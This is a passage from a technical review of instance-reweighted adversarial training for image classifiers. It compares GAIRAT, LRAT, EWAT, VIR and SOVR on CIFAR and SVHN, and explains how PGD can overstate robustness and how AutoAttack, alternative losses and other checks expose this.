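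Fakorede and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with parts of their weighting scheme used separately. One part was a vulnerability score, $7e^{-10p_y}$, where $p_y$ is the true class's probability on the unaltered image. Its largest value is about 22,000 times its smallest, the same ratio as for GAIRAT's weights with λ = 0. Used alone, the score raised accuracy under PGD from 51.6% to 54.5% but lowered it under AutoAttack from 47.9% to 45.5%. The full weight multiplies this score by a measure of how much the attack changes the network's output, and adds a floor of 0.007. Training with the full weight gave 48.2% accuracy under AutoAttack.

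The recovery fits their explanation, but it does not show that the floor caused it, because the full weight also includes the second score. A direct test would be to train with only the vulnerability score and several floors. If robustness fell because easy images lost their influence, it should recover as the floor rises, even though hard images still have the largest weights.

Kim and colleagues' EWAT comes close to such a test. It adds 1 to each image's weight, so no image has less weight than in standard AT. In Kanai and colleagues' comparison, EWAT's accuracy under AutoAttack on the small network was 48.2%, about the same as standard AT's 48.0%. This favours the lost-influence account, although EWAT also chooses which images to emphasise differently from GAIRAT.

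In all three accounts, more images end up close to a decision boundary. The accounts could describe successive stages of one process, in which easy images lose influence, their features drift towards those of other classes, and their margins shrink. Two experiments could help distinguish them. The first would assign GAIRAT's weights to images at random. If robustness fell just as far, the problem would be the extreme inequality of the weights rather than the emphasis on hard images. The second would freeze a GAIRAT network's features and retrain only its final layer, with all images weighted equally. If overlapping features cause the weakness, this should restore little of the lost robustness.

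### Lower robustness and an inflated PGD score

Weighting can make a network less robust, and it can also make PGD overestimate its robustness. We can split a change in the PGD score into these two effects by using AutoAttack accuracy as an approximation of true robustness.

The next table shows this split for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 results from Kanai's group and CIFAR-10 results from Fakorede's group. Each figure is the difference, in percentage points, from standard AT in the same study.

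| Weighting | AutoAttack accuracy | PGD's overestimate | PGD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIRAT, CIFAR-10 (Kanai) | −10.3 | +19.8 | +9.5 |
| MAIL, CIFAR-10 (Kanai) | −8.4 | +10.9 | +2.5 |
| GAIRAT, CIFAR-100 (Kanai) | −3.9 | +2.2 | −1.7 |
| Vulnerability score alone (Fakorede) | −2.4 | +5.4 | +2.9 |
| Full weight (Fakorede) | +0.3 | +4.6 | +4.8 |

On CIFAR-10, GAIRAT lost about ten points of robustness, but PGD's overestimate grew by almost twenty, so the loss looked like a gain. On CIFAR-100, the overestimate grew too little to hide the loss. The two effects are clearest in the last row, where Fakorede's full weight left robustness almost unchanged, yet nearly all of its 4.8-point gain under PGD was overestimate. A method can therefore repair the damage to a network and still produce a misleading PGD score.

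The two effects also need different explanations. Margins that are small relative to the logits' gradients make a network easier to fool. Kanai and colleagues attributed the high PGD scores to small cross-entropy gradients, which were smallest for GAIRAT and MAIL among the methods they compared. PGD discards the size of the gradient, so small gradients alone should not stop it. But they may be a sign that the contributions of different classes partly cancel, which could also send PGD in the wrong direction.

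A robustness score can be inflated even without reweighting. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) found that ordinary TRADES, which weights all images equally, sometimes produces networks whose PGD accuracy is far above their AutoAttack accuracy. In robust overfitting, by contrast, the PGD score falls along with the robustness.

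## Tests that separate robustness from a failed attack

When a network scores much higher under PGD than under AutoAttack, PGD has missed adversarial examples that AutoAttack found. The gap alone does not identify the cause, but evaluators can narrow it down by changing one part of the attack at a time, such as its loss, its target class or the source of its gradients.

### Changing the loss

The cheapest check is to repeat PGD with the same steps and limit but a different loss. The CW loss compares the true class only with its nearest rival, so it avoids both underflow and the averaging over wrong classes that misleads cross-entropy when logits are small. Its value still depends on the scale of the logits. Croce and Hein removed that dependence with the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss:

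$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

Here $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. The numerator is the logit margin, so the loss is positive only when the network is wrong. A constant added to every logit cancels within each difference, and a constant that multiplies every logit cancels between the numerator and the denominator. The ten-class example from earlier shows both effects:

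| Logits | Cross-entropy | CW | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 0.8 and eight zeros | 1.561 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| The same, plus 5 | 1.561 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| The same, times 10 | 0.127 | −2.0 | −0.2 |

Maximizing DLR also leads to the change that fools the network in the one-pixel version of that example. DLR rises from −0.2 to 0.08 for that change and falls to −0.59 for the opposite change, whereas cross-entropy is higher for the opposite change.

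Across the networks that Croce and Hein tested with an L-infinity limit, CW attacks left accuracy up to 21 points higher than DLR attacks, and never more than 5 points lower. But DLR can fail where cross-entropy succeeds, so an evaluator needs both losses. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) tested two defences that reject suspicious images. Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size, left the first with 3% accuracy when it used cross-entropy but 68% when it used DLR. The figures for the second were 2% and 20%. The second defence often gave all classes nearly the same score, which made the denominator of DLR extremely small.

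DLR is also undefined for fewer than three classes. For a two-class task, *Busting the Paper Ballot* kept only the numerator, which is the CW loss.

### Scaling the logits and targeting each class

A logit-scale sweep keeps the cross-entropy loss and multiplies the logits by a range of constants α. The α at which accuracy is lowest can also suggest what is wrong. If it is well below 1, the logits are probably so large that the gradient underflows. If it is well above 1, small logits are probably spreading the gradient over too many classes. A minimum at α = 1 does not rule out a poor choice of target class or an imbalance between the true class and its rival.

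An ordinary CW or DLR attack pursues whichever wrong class is currently closest, although another class may be easier to reach. A targeted attack picks one wrong class $t$, tries to raise its logit above the true class's, and then starts again with the next class. Croce and Hein adapted DLR for this purpose:

$$\mathrm{DLR}_t = \frac{z_t - z_y}{z_{\pi_1} - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(z_{\pi_3} + z_{\pi_4}\right)}$$

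The targeted attack aimed at the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the original image, which on CIFAR-10 are all the wrong classes. In 35 of 36 comparisons on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, it lowered accuracy further than five restarts of the untargeted attack. Switching from the untargeted to the targeted attack lowered accuracy only from 46.0% to 44.3% for Mądry's network, but from 50.3% to 41.7% for MMA. A poor choice of target class may therefore be why MMA looked as robust as standard AT under PGD and CW in Kanai's tests but not under AutoAttack.

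### More steps, restarts and larger limits

Running an attack for more steps can reveal that it stopped too early. One ensemble defence that Pintor and colleagues re-examined had 48% accuracy under its original 10-step attack and 0% under 100 steps. Restarts help when the attack gets stuck at a local maximum of the loss. Convergence shows only that the loss has stopped rising, so neither extra steps nor restarts help when the network correctly classifies the image with the highest loss.

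The number of steps is also a poor measure of an attack's strength. Croce and Hein ran PGD for 1,000 steps with each of seven fixed step sizes on networks from Mądry's and Zhang's groups. The loss tended to level off below the value Auto-PGD reached in the same number of steps.

Raising the perturbation limit tests an attack against results that must hold for any classifier:

- Accuracy cannot rise with the limit, because the larger set of permitted images contains the smaller one.
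- At 128/255, every image can become the same uniform grey. A deterministic classifier gives that grey image a single label, so on a balanced ten-class test set true robust accuracy is at most 10%.
- At 255/255, every image can become any other, so true robust accuracy is zero as long as the classifier uses at least two labels.

*Busting the Paper Ballot* reported failed attacks on classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. Under Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy, a ResNet-20's accuracy rose with the perturbation limit, from 16.8% at 4/255 to 30.4% at 8/255 and 64.4% at 255/255. With the numerator of DLR as the loss, accuracy was 0% at all three limits. These networks had ordinary training and no defence. The masking came from logits that were very far apart, such as 49.2 and −48.6 for one image, which left the cross-entropy attack with no gradient.

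This check can miss the failure that small logits cause. In the one-pixel example, PGD on the cross-entropy lowers the pixel when it should raise it, and so fails at a limit of 0.3 units. If the limit exceeds 2 units, the attack can lower the pixel far enough to reach one of the eight distant classes and fool the network. Accuracy would then fall to zero as the limit grew, even though the attack failed at 0.3 units.

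### Attacks that do not use the network's gradients

Square and SPSA don't use gradients, so they normally do worse than PGD. Mądry's network kept 53.1% accuracy under Square, nine points more than under the full AutoAttack suite. If Square beats a gradient attack, something is wrong with the gradient attack.

The handicap of a gradient-free attack also makes it miss smaller failures. On MMA, accuracy was 55.5% under Square and 50.1% under Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy, but AutoAttack reduced it to 41.4%. An evaluator who compared only the first two results would have found nothing suspicious. A gradient-free attack also needs a score to guide its search. Using the cross-entropy can lead to the same fault as in PGD, so a margin is safer.

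A transferred attack is prepared on a substitute network, so it uses less information about the target than a direct attack. If it still works better, that is strong evidence of gradient masking. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) reports a clear case among defences that compress and decompress an image before classifying it. With a compression model called Hyperprior, accuracy on ImageNet was 78.7% both on unaltered images and under PGD at 8/255. Images made by attacking the classifier without its defence reduced accuracy to 27.2%.

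Räber and colleagues also replaced Hyperprior's gradient with random noise. After 400 steps at 16/255, accuracy was 76.6% with the noise and 77.8% with the real gradient, so the real gradient was no better than a random direction.

A failed transferred attack is weak evidence of robustness. Pintor and colleagues tested a defence based on JPEG compression, and three transferred attacks left it with 51% to 74% accuracy. A direct attack that used an approximate gradient for the compression step reduced accuracy to 1%. For a reweighted network, the natural substitute on which to generate transferred attacks is an unweighted network with the same architecture and training data.

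### AutoAttack's four components

AutoAttack combines several of these checks with fixed settings, so that evaluators do not have to tune them for each defence:

1. Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy, for 100 steps.
2. Auto-PGD on the targeted DLR loss, for 100 steps on each of nine target classes.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. It repeatedly treats the boundary between the true class and a target class as flat, and it succeeds if the perturbation it finds is within the limit. It also tries nine target classes.
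4. Square, with 5,000 queries per image.

Auto-PGD starts with a step size of twice the perturbation limit and adds some momentum from the previous step. It has set checkpoints, the first after 22 of the 100 steps. At each one, it halves the step size if fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if neither the step size nor the best loss has changed since then. After halving, it continues from the best point so far.

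The next table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies from Croce and Hein. Atzmon's defence is the one with very large logits. Chan's defence regularises the network's gradients. Xiao's k-winners-take-all keeps only the largest outputs in a layer, which makes the network's output discontinuous.

| Network | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard AT (Mądry) | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
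| MMA | 50.12% | 41.74% | 42.47% | 55.53% | 41.44% |
| Atzmon | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| Chan | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% |
| k-winners-take-all | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

Three of the four attacks fail badly on at least one network in the study. The largest gap between each attack and the best attack on the same network was 89 points for the cross-entropy attack, 70 for Square, 59 for FAB and less than 12 for targeted DLR.

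One adversarial example is enough to show that a network is not robust on an image, so AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if the network classifies it correctly under all four attacks. Taking the lowest of the four scores would overstate robustness, because the attacks succeed on different images. With the k-winners-take-all defense, the network's accuracy under Square alone was 20.44%, but the other attacks fooled it on a further 194 of the 10,000 test images.

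### Indicators of attack failure

An evaluator can also inspect the attack while it runs. Pintor and colleagues defined six indicators, each with a remedy:

| Indicator | Warning sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or its computation fails | Approximate the faulty part of the network |
| Unstable predictions | The loss differs by 10% or more, on average, at 100 random points very close to the image | Average the loss over random perturbations |
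| Silent success | The attack finds an adversarial example but returns a later point that is not one | Keep the best point |
| Incomplete optimisation | The last 10 steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | Use more or larger steps |
| Transfer failure | The image fools the substitute but not the target | Attack the whole defence |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with no perturbation limit | Change the loss |

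The first two checks come before the attack, on about ten images, and the next three come after it. If these five find no problem and the attack still fails, the last check runs the attack without a limit, again on a few images.

Silent success is an ordinary programming error that Pintor and colleagues found in the PGD code of the four most widely used Python attack libraries. They also tested an adversarially trained network with 48% accuracy under PGD, and it triggered none of the indicators.

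The sixth indicator gave a warning for all six recent robust classifiers tested with Auto-PGD, and the paper describes those evaluations as unreliable. However, one failure among ten images is enough to trigger the warning, and the warning gives no estimate of how much lower the true accuracy is.

The indicators can also miss the problem that small logits cause. If PGD starts from the unaltered image in the one-pixel example, the gradient is not zero, the loss is smooth, the attack converges and no adversarial example lies on its path. There is no substitute network, and the attack succeeds without a perturbation limit. None of the six indicators would flag a problem, even though the attack missed an adversarial example within the limit. Pintor and colleagues compare their method to software testing, which can find known kinds of bug but cannot show that a program has none.

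### Planting an adversarial example

A more direct test of an attack is to give it a network that certainly has an adversarial example. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, proposed this procedure for each test image:

1. Sample random points well inside the perturbation limit and others exactly on it.
2. Pass both groups through every layer of the network except the last.
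3. Train a new last layer with two classes to tell the groups apart. If it cannot do so perfectly, skip the image.
4. Rescale the new layer so that its logits have the same range as the original network's.
5. Run the original attack from the unaltered image. Every sampled point on the limit is now an adversarial example, so a strong enough attack should find one.
6. Try about as many random points as the attack made queries. If random search also succeeds often, the test is too easy to reveal much.

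The original evaluations of 11 out of 13 published defences failed this test. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11 defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two. A failure shows that the attack used in the evaluation could not have distinguished a robust network from a vulnerable one, but it does not prove that the defence is weak.

This test can miss attack failures on reweighted models. With only two classes, cross-entropy has no distant classes to average over, and its gradient points in the same direction as the CW loss gradient. If averaging is why PGD fails on GAIRAT, PGD could pass the planted test on GAIRAT's features and still fail on GAIRAT itself. A version that kept all ten classes would be more informative. Zimmermann and colleagues expected unusual defences to need their own versions of the test.

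### Which checks GAIRAT passed

| Check | Result for GAIRAT | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| More PGD steps | Accuracy levelled off by 100 steps | Passed |
| Five restarts of 40 steps | Larger drop than for standard AT, but still ahead | Passed, with a warning sign |
| CW loss | Less accurate than standard AT in later tests | Failed |
| Sweep of the logit scale | PGD strongest at α = 10 | Failed |
| Square and SPSA | Both stronger than PGD | Failed |
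| AutoAttack | Less accurate than standard AT in every CIFAR-10 comparison | Failed |
| Transferred attack, larger limits | Not in the GAIRAT paper | Unknown |
| Failure indicators, planted example | Proposed after GAIRAT | Unknown |

GAIRAT passed the checks that run the same attack for longer and failed those that change the loss, the scale or the source of the gradient. The convergence test in *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* was also less demanding than its range of 10 to 100 steps suggests. Each step was one-fortieth of the perturbation limit, so PGD needed 40 steps to move a pixel from its original value to the limit, and shorter runs could not explore the whole permitted region.

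### Adaptive attacks and the limits of AutoAttack

AutoAttack can still overestimate robustness. The accuracy of k-winners-take-all was 18.5% under AutoAttack, but fell to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images when Croce and Hein gave Square twice as many queries and ten restarts. Pintor and colleagues reduced it to 9% on 100 images with PGD by averaging the loss over 2,000 random perturbations and correcting the other faults their indicators had found.

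The second of these is an adaptive attack, one designed around a particular defence. Räber and colleagues used a different adaptive attack against Hyperprior. They trained a separate network to imitate the compression step, then computed the prediction with the real defence and the gradient with the imitation. Accuracy at 8/255 fell to 0.02%, compared with 78.7% under ordinary PGD.

Their results for CRDR, a different compression model, show that the basic checks still matter in an adaptive evaluation. Räber and colleagues argue that defences with more realistic reconstructions are harder to attack, and their main comparisons use 10-step attacks. At 8/255, increasing the attack from 10 to 400 steps reduced accuracy from 24.4% to 6.5% in CRDR's more realistic setting and from 8.6% to 1.5% in the less realistic one. The advantage of the more realistic setting therefore shrank from 15.8 points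 to about 5.

An AutoAttack score also depends on what the attacker knew. Guesmi and Shafique (2025), in *DRIFT*, put learned filters in front of an ImageNet classifier and reported 74.3% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. The attacker knew the classifier but not that the filters existed, so the 74.3% is accuracy under a transferred attack. They separately consider attackers who know about the filters.

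To adapt an attack to a reweighted network, the attacker examines the logits and chooses a loss, a scale and target classes to suit them, since the network has no filter or compression step to imitate.

AutoAttack includes a strong version of PGD and three other attacks, so accuracy should nearly always be lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, and a gap between the two does not by itself prove gradient masking. In Croce and Hein's tests, accuracy fell from 55.3% under Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss to 53.1% under AutoAttack for TRADES, and from 57.0% to 53.4% for Rice's early-stopped network. The useful comparison is with the gap for an unweighted network trained in the same way. In Kanai's tests on the small network, the gap was more than five times as large for GAIRAT as for standard AT, and the sweep of the logit scale then suggested a cause.

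### What certified bounds add

Every attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy. A certificate is a proof that no permitted perturbation changes the network's prediction on a given image, so the share of images that are both correctly classified and certified is a lower bound. Kanai's criterion for potentially misclassified images would provide such a proof with valid Lipschitz constants.

The lower bound on robust accuracy from verification and the upper bound from attacks can be very close. Huan Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits for certification. Its verified robust accuracy was at least 93.32%, and its accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%, so the true figure lies between the two and about 64 of the 10,000 test images remain undecided.

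Certificates of robustness could settle a comparison between weighted and unweighted training without relying on a strong attack. If the weighted network's certified accuracy exceeded the unweighted network's accuracy under attack, that would prove the weighted network more robust. Such proofs are difficult for networks that were not built for them, and a low certified accuracy may only mean that the method failed to find proofs. Zimmermann and colleagues noted in 2022 that certified defences were still less robust than adversarial training.

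### A procedure for evaluating a new weighting method

1. Train weighted and unweighted versions with the same network, schedule and set of random seeds. Choose checkpoints on held-out images with a margin-based attack, because PGD on the cross-entropy may favour the epochs at which it overestimates robustness most.
2. Inspect the attack on a few images. Look for zero gradients, a loss that is still rising at the last step, and adversarial examples that the code finds but does not return.
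3. Run PGD with the cross-entropy, CW and DLR losses, then sweep the logit scale with the cross-entropy.
4. Run AutoAttack on both versions and report the score for each component as well as the combined score.
5. Run Square with extra queries, and transfer adversarial images from each version to the other. If either attack beats a gradient attack, find out why and repeat step 3 with a better loss or scale.
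6. Raise the perturbation limit until accuracy reaches zero, and check that it never rises on the way.
7. Count an image as robust only if it survives every attack within the original limit. Compare the two versions on that count, and report the variation across seeds and the accuracy on unaltered images alongside it.

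## Weighting schemes built to withstand stronger attacks

Researchers responded to GAIRAT's failure in two ways. Three methods, LRAT, EWAT and VIR, still multiply each image's loss by a weight, but stop easy images from losing nearly all their influence. A fourth, SOVR, trains on easy images in the usual way and gives hard images a different loss. The table shows how each method changed accuracy under AutoAttack, in percentage points, relative to an unweighted baseline from the same study.

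| Method | Baseline | CIFAR-10, small | CIFAR-10, wide | SVHN | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRAT | Standard AT | 0.0 | −0.1 | −0.2 | – |
| EWAT | Standard AT | +0.2 | −0.3 | +2.0 | −0.2 |
| VIR-AT | Standard AT | +0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SOVR | Standard AT | +1.4 | +1.2 | +2.9 | +0.6 |
| VIR-TRADES | TRADES | +2.7 | +1.5 | +4.4 | +1.4 |
| TSOVR | TRADES | +1.0 | +0.4 | +0.5 | +1.4 |

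LRAT, EWAT and VIR-AT avoid GAIRAT's large losses, but on CIFAR-10 they do no better than equal weights. SOVR and the two methods built on TRADES do gain, though not always because of their unequal weights.

### Weighting several attacks on one image

LRAT (locally reweighted adversarial training) follows from the argument by Gao and colleagues that an image can be safe from one attack and vulnerable to another. It attacks every training image twice, once with PGD and once with CW, and minimises

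$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\big[C-\sum_j \omega_{ij}\big]_+ L(x_i,y_i)+\sum_j \omega_{ij}\,L(\tilde{x}_{ij},y_i)\Big)$$

Here $j$ runs over the two attacks, and $[\cdot]_+$ replaces a negative number with zero. The weight is $\omega = 2\sqrt{1-V}$, where $V$ is the probability of the true class for the PGD version and the probability margin for the CW version. If an image's two weights add up to less than $C = 0.1$, the first term uses the unaltered image to make up the difference.

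Gao and colleagues describe this as reweighting among the attacked versions of each image and not between images, but the formula does not keep an image's total weight constant. If both attacks leave the true class with a probability of 0.2 and its rival with 0.6, the weights are 1.79 and 2.37, or 4.16 in total. If the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05, the total is 1.08. Hard images therefore still get more weight, about four times as much in this example.

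Under AutoAttack, LRAT was about as robust as standard AT, scoring 48.60% versus 48.57% on a ResNet-18 and 46.13% versus 46.21% on a WRN-32-10. It gained 1.9 points under PGD on both networks, and under CW it gained 0.8 points on the ResNet-18 and 1.5 on the WRN-32-10, but LRAT uses both attacks in training.

Training on a second attack seems to have added nothing under AutoAttack. Without the floor, the ResNet-18 reached 47.7% with PGD alone, 47.8% with CW alone and 47.8% with both. Adding the floor raised this to 48.6%, or to 48.9% when the floor used the PGD version of the image instead of the unaltered one. It is not obvious why the floor should matter so much, because before the weights are rescaled to average 1, it applies only to images whose true class keeps a probability of about 0.9995 or more under both attacks. Few attacked images probably meet that condition. The reported spread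 comes from repeating the test attacks five times, not from retraining the networks, so some of the gain may be chance.

### Weighting by entropy

EWAT (entropy-weighted adversarial training), from Kim and colleagues, adds a weight to the ordinary loss instead of replacing it:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1+\bar{w}_i)\,L(\tilde{x}_i,y_i),\qquad w_i=-\sum_k p_k(\tilde{x}_i)\log p_k(\tilde{x}_i)$$

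The raw weight $w_i$ is the entropy of the network's prediction on the attacked image, and $\bar{w}_i$ is that entropy divided by its average over the batch. Suppose a batch contains two images with entropies of 0.97 and 0.11. Their total weights are 2.80 and 1.20, so a ninefold difference in entropy becomes a 2.3-fold difference in weight. Even an image with zero entropy has a total weight of 1, which is half the average of 2.

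Entropy also treats the hardest images differently from κ or the probability margin. It is near zero whether the network gives a probability of 0.98 to the true class or to a wrong one. EWAT therefore puts its extra weight on uncertain predictions, while GAIRAT and MAIL put theirs on the images the network gets most wrong. Those are the images that Liu's and Lee's groups found harmful.

Kim and colleagues reported an impressive increase in robust accuracy with EWAT. They returned to the idea two years later in *Rethinking the Entropy of Instance in Adversarial Training* (Kim, Tack and colleagues, 2023). But under AutoAttack, the controlled comparison by Kanai and colleagues found a clear gain over standard AT only on SVHN, with 47.6% against 45.6%. On CIFAR-10, EWAT matched standard AT on the small network and was slightly behind it on the wide one, with 51.6% against 51.9%.

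EWAT avoided GAIRAT's inflated PGD score. On the small network, its accuracy was 52.3% under PGD and 56.8% under SPSA, almost the same as for standard AT. It was also 0.4 to 1.2 points more accurate on unaltered images in all four settings.

Entropy was later used in SAAD, the distillation method described earlier. Lee and Chung found that, given one perturbation that transfers from the student to the teacher and one that does not, the teacher's entropy ranks them correctly about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Students were also more robust when the weights were based on the teacher's entropy on attacked images rather than on unaltered ones.

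### Weighting by vulnerability, with a floor

VIR (vulnerability-aware instance reweighting) is the scheme by Fakorede and colleagues whose separate parts appeared earlier. One of their motives was that adversarial training serves some classes much worse than others. They cite a network with a robust accuracy of about 17% on cats and 59% on ships. For standard AT, the full weight is

$$w = 7e^{-10\,p_y(x)}\;\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(\tilde{x})\big)+0.007$$

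An image gets a large weight if the network is unsure of it before the attack and the attack changes the prediction a lot. For an image with $p_y = 0.2$ and a divergence of 0.5, the weight is 0.48. For one with $p_y = 0.95$ and a divergence of 0.05, the weight is 0.007, and almost all of that comes from the floor. The first weight is about 68 times the second, and without the floor it would be about 18,000 times the second.

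Fakorede and colleagues varied the floor while keeping the rest of the weight fixed, which tests whether easy images need a minimum influence. These results are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Training | PGD-100 | CW | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIR-AT, no floor | 57.20% | 51.25% | 47.32% |
| VIR-AT, floor of 0.007 | 56.42% | 52.18% | 48.21% |
| VIR-AT, floor of 0.1 | 53.52% | 52.20% | 48.17% |
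| Standard AT | 51.58% | 51.75% | 47.92% |

Adding the small floor raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.9 points, which supports the view that near-zero weights do harm. Raising the floor to 0.1 left AutoAttack accuracy unchanged but lowered PGD accuracy by 2.9 points. So the more unequal weights raised PGD accuracy without making the network more robust. Even with the best floor, VIR-AT was only 0.3 points ahead of standard AT, and on the wide network it scored 51.94% against standard AT's 51.90%.

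VIR-TRADES applies a similar weight to the KL term of TRADES, with constants of 8, 3 and 1.6 instead of 7, 10 and 0.007. On the ResNet-18, it reached 51.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 48.3% for TRADES. The lead was almost the same under an ensemble attack based on margin decomposition, so it does not seem to depend on a weakness in AutoAttack.

However, every weight in VIR-TRADES is at least 1.6, so the weights do not average 1. The KL term already has a coefficient of 5, which makes the combined coefficient at least 8 for every image, while the TRADES baseline used 4 on the ResNet-18 and 6 on the wide network. A larger coefficient generally increases robustness but lowers accuracy on unaltered images, and on the ResNet-18 VIR-TRADES was 1.5 points less accurate than TRADES on those images.

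When Fakorede and colleagues reduced the constant from 8 to 1, the weights became nearly equal, at 1.87 and 1.60 for the two example images above. The network still reached 50.1% accuracy under AutoAttack, which suggests that about 1.8 of the 2.7 points gained over TRADES require hardly any difference in weight between images. Testing TRADES with a coefficient of 8 or more would show whether the rest of the gain comes from the weights.

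### Changing the loss for hard images

Kanai and colleagues concluded from their study of logit margins that raising the weight on cross-entropy is a poor way to help hard images. Their method, SOVR (switching one-vs-the-rest), gives those images another loss. Cross-entropy equals $-z_y + \log\sum_k e^{z_k}$. The one-vs-the-rest loss (OVR) has a separate logarithm for each class:

$$L_{\mathrm{OVR}} = -z_y+\sum_k \log\left(1+e^{z_k}\right)$$

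Using the one-vs-rest (OVR) loss amounts to training a separate yes-or-no classifier for each class. The loss is small only if the true class's logit is well above zero and every other logit is well below zero. It is never smaller than cross-entropy. In the ten-class example with logits of 1.0, 0.8 and eight zeros, cross-entropy is 1.56 and OVR is 7.03.

SOVR sorts the attacked images in each batch by logit margin and minimises

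$$\frac{1}{n}\Big[\sum_{i\in S}L_{\mathrm{CE}}(\tilde{x}_i,y_i)+\lambda\sum_{i\in H}L_{\mathrm{OVR}}(\tilde{x}_i,y_i)\Big]$$

$H$ contains the $M$% of images with the smallest margins, and $S$ contains the rest. On the small CIFAR-10 network, $M$ is 40 and λ (again a new constant) is 0.4. In a batch of ten images, the four with the smallest margins would get the OVR loss, and the other six would keep ordinary cross-entropy at full weight. SOVR adds negligible computation because it reuses the same PGD examples.

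The case for OVR rests on the simplified problem from earlier, in which training moves one image's logits directly. With OVR, the margin $m$ follows

$$\frac{m}{2}+e^{m/2}=wt+1$$

After long training, the margin $m$ is roughly $2\log(wt)$ with OVR, compared with $\log(Kwt)$ with cross-entropy. Kanai and colleagues proved that the ratio of the two margins tends to 2, whatever the weights and the number of classes. OVR's margin grows larger because the pressure to widen it fades more slowly, in proportion to $e^{-m/2}$ instead of $e^{-m}$.

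The factor of two is a limit, though, and the margins approach it slowly. Solving both equations for ten classes gives these margins:

| Training time | Cross-entropy, weight 1 | OVR, weight 1 | OVR, weight 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 6.8 | 9.1 | 7.2 |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 13.8 | 12.0 |

At the weight of 0.4 that SOVR uses, OVR overtakes cross-entropy only once the margin reaches about 6.4. The average margin for standard AT on the small network was 3.66, and SOVR applies OVR to the images with the smallest margins, so for those images the simplified problem predicts slower growth with OVR than with cross-entropy.

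Margins grew in practice, but by much less than a factor of two. SOVR raised the average margin from 3.66 to 4.34 on the small network and from 6.96 to 8.56 on the wide one. The averages hardly changed on CIFAR-100 and SVHN, although SVHN showed the largest gain under AutoAttack. The larger ratios reported earlier come from networks trained with OVR on every image at full weight.

OVR also pushes down the logits of classes that are not yet close rivals harder than cross-entropy does, which may matter more. In the ten-class example, a weight of 0.4 gives each of the eight distant classes a gradient of 0.20, compared with 0.08 under cross-entropy. This stronger push on distant classes could explain why SOVR was the most robust of the compared methods under AutoAttack's two targeted attacks, which try the wrong classes one by one. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

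Giving every image the OVR loss increased the margins further but widened the gap between training and test accuracy. Accuracy under AutoAttack was highest at $M = 40$. Choosing which images get the loss therefore seems to help, at least on this network.

### SOVR under different attacks

Kanai and colleagues trained each method three times, and the table gives the average accuracy under AutoAttack with the standard deviation across runs. TSOVR combines SOVR with TRADES by using SOVR for the label term on unaltered images.

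| Method | CIFAR-10, small | CIFAR-10, wide | SVHN | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard AT | 48.0 ± 0.2 | 51.9 ± 0.5 | 45.6 ± 0.4 | 23.7 ± 0.3 |
| EWAT | 48.2 ± 0.7 | 51.6 ± 0.3 | 47.6 ± 0.4 | 23.5 ± 0.1 |
| SOVR | 49.4 ± 0.3 | 53.1 ± 0.2 | 48.5 ± 0.4 | 24.3 ± 0.2 |
| TRADES | 48.8 ± 0.3 | 52.9 ± 0.3 | 49.4 ± 0.3 | 23.2 ± 0.1 |
| TSOVR | 49.8 ± 0.1 | 53.3 ± 0.1 | 49.9 ± 0.0 | 24.6 ± 0.1 |

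SOVR beats standard AT in every column, and its accuracy on unaltered images is within a point of standard AT's. It beats TRADES by a smaller margin on CIFAR-10, 0.6 points on the small network and 0.2 on the wide one, and trails it on SVHN.

An evaluator who relied on PGD would have kept GAIRAT and rejected SOVR. On the small network, SOVR scored 50.9% under PGD, below standard AT's 52.5%, but it led under CW (51.5% to 50.0%) and SPSA (57.7% to 56.8%). SOVR's accuracy fell by only 1.5 points from PGD to AutoAttack, compared with 4.5 for standard AT, so SOVR also led under AutoAttack.

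In the logit-scaling test, which multiplies the logits by 0.1, 1, 10 or 100 during the attack, SOVR had the lowest accuracy of the compared methods on the small CIFAR-10 network. Kanai and colleagues attribute this to the other methods' inflated resistance to PGD, since SOVR's accuracy did not consistently fall as the scale rose. The result does not overturn the AutoAttack ranking, because SOVR's accuracy under logit scaling stayed above its AutoAttack accuracy, which is therefore the tighter upper bound on robust accuracy.

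SOVR also scored higher than standard AT on CIFAR-10 when the perturbation limit was larger than in training. On the small network, SOVR scored 30.3% and standard AT 28.6% at 12/255. At 16/255, the scores were 14.3% and 13.6%, a gap no larger than the variation between runs.

### How much of the gain is secure

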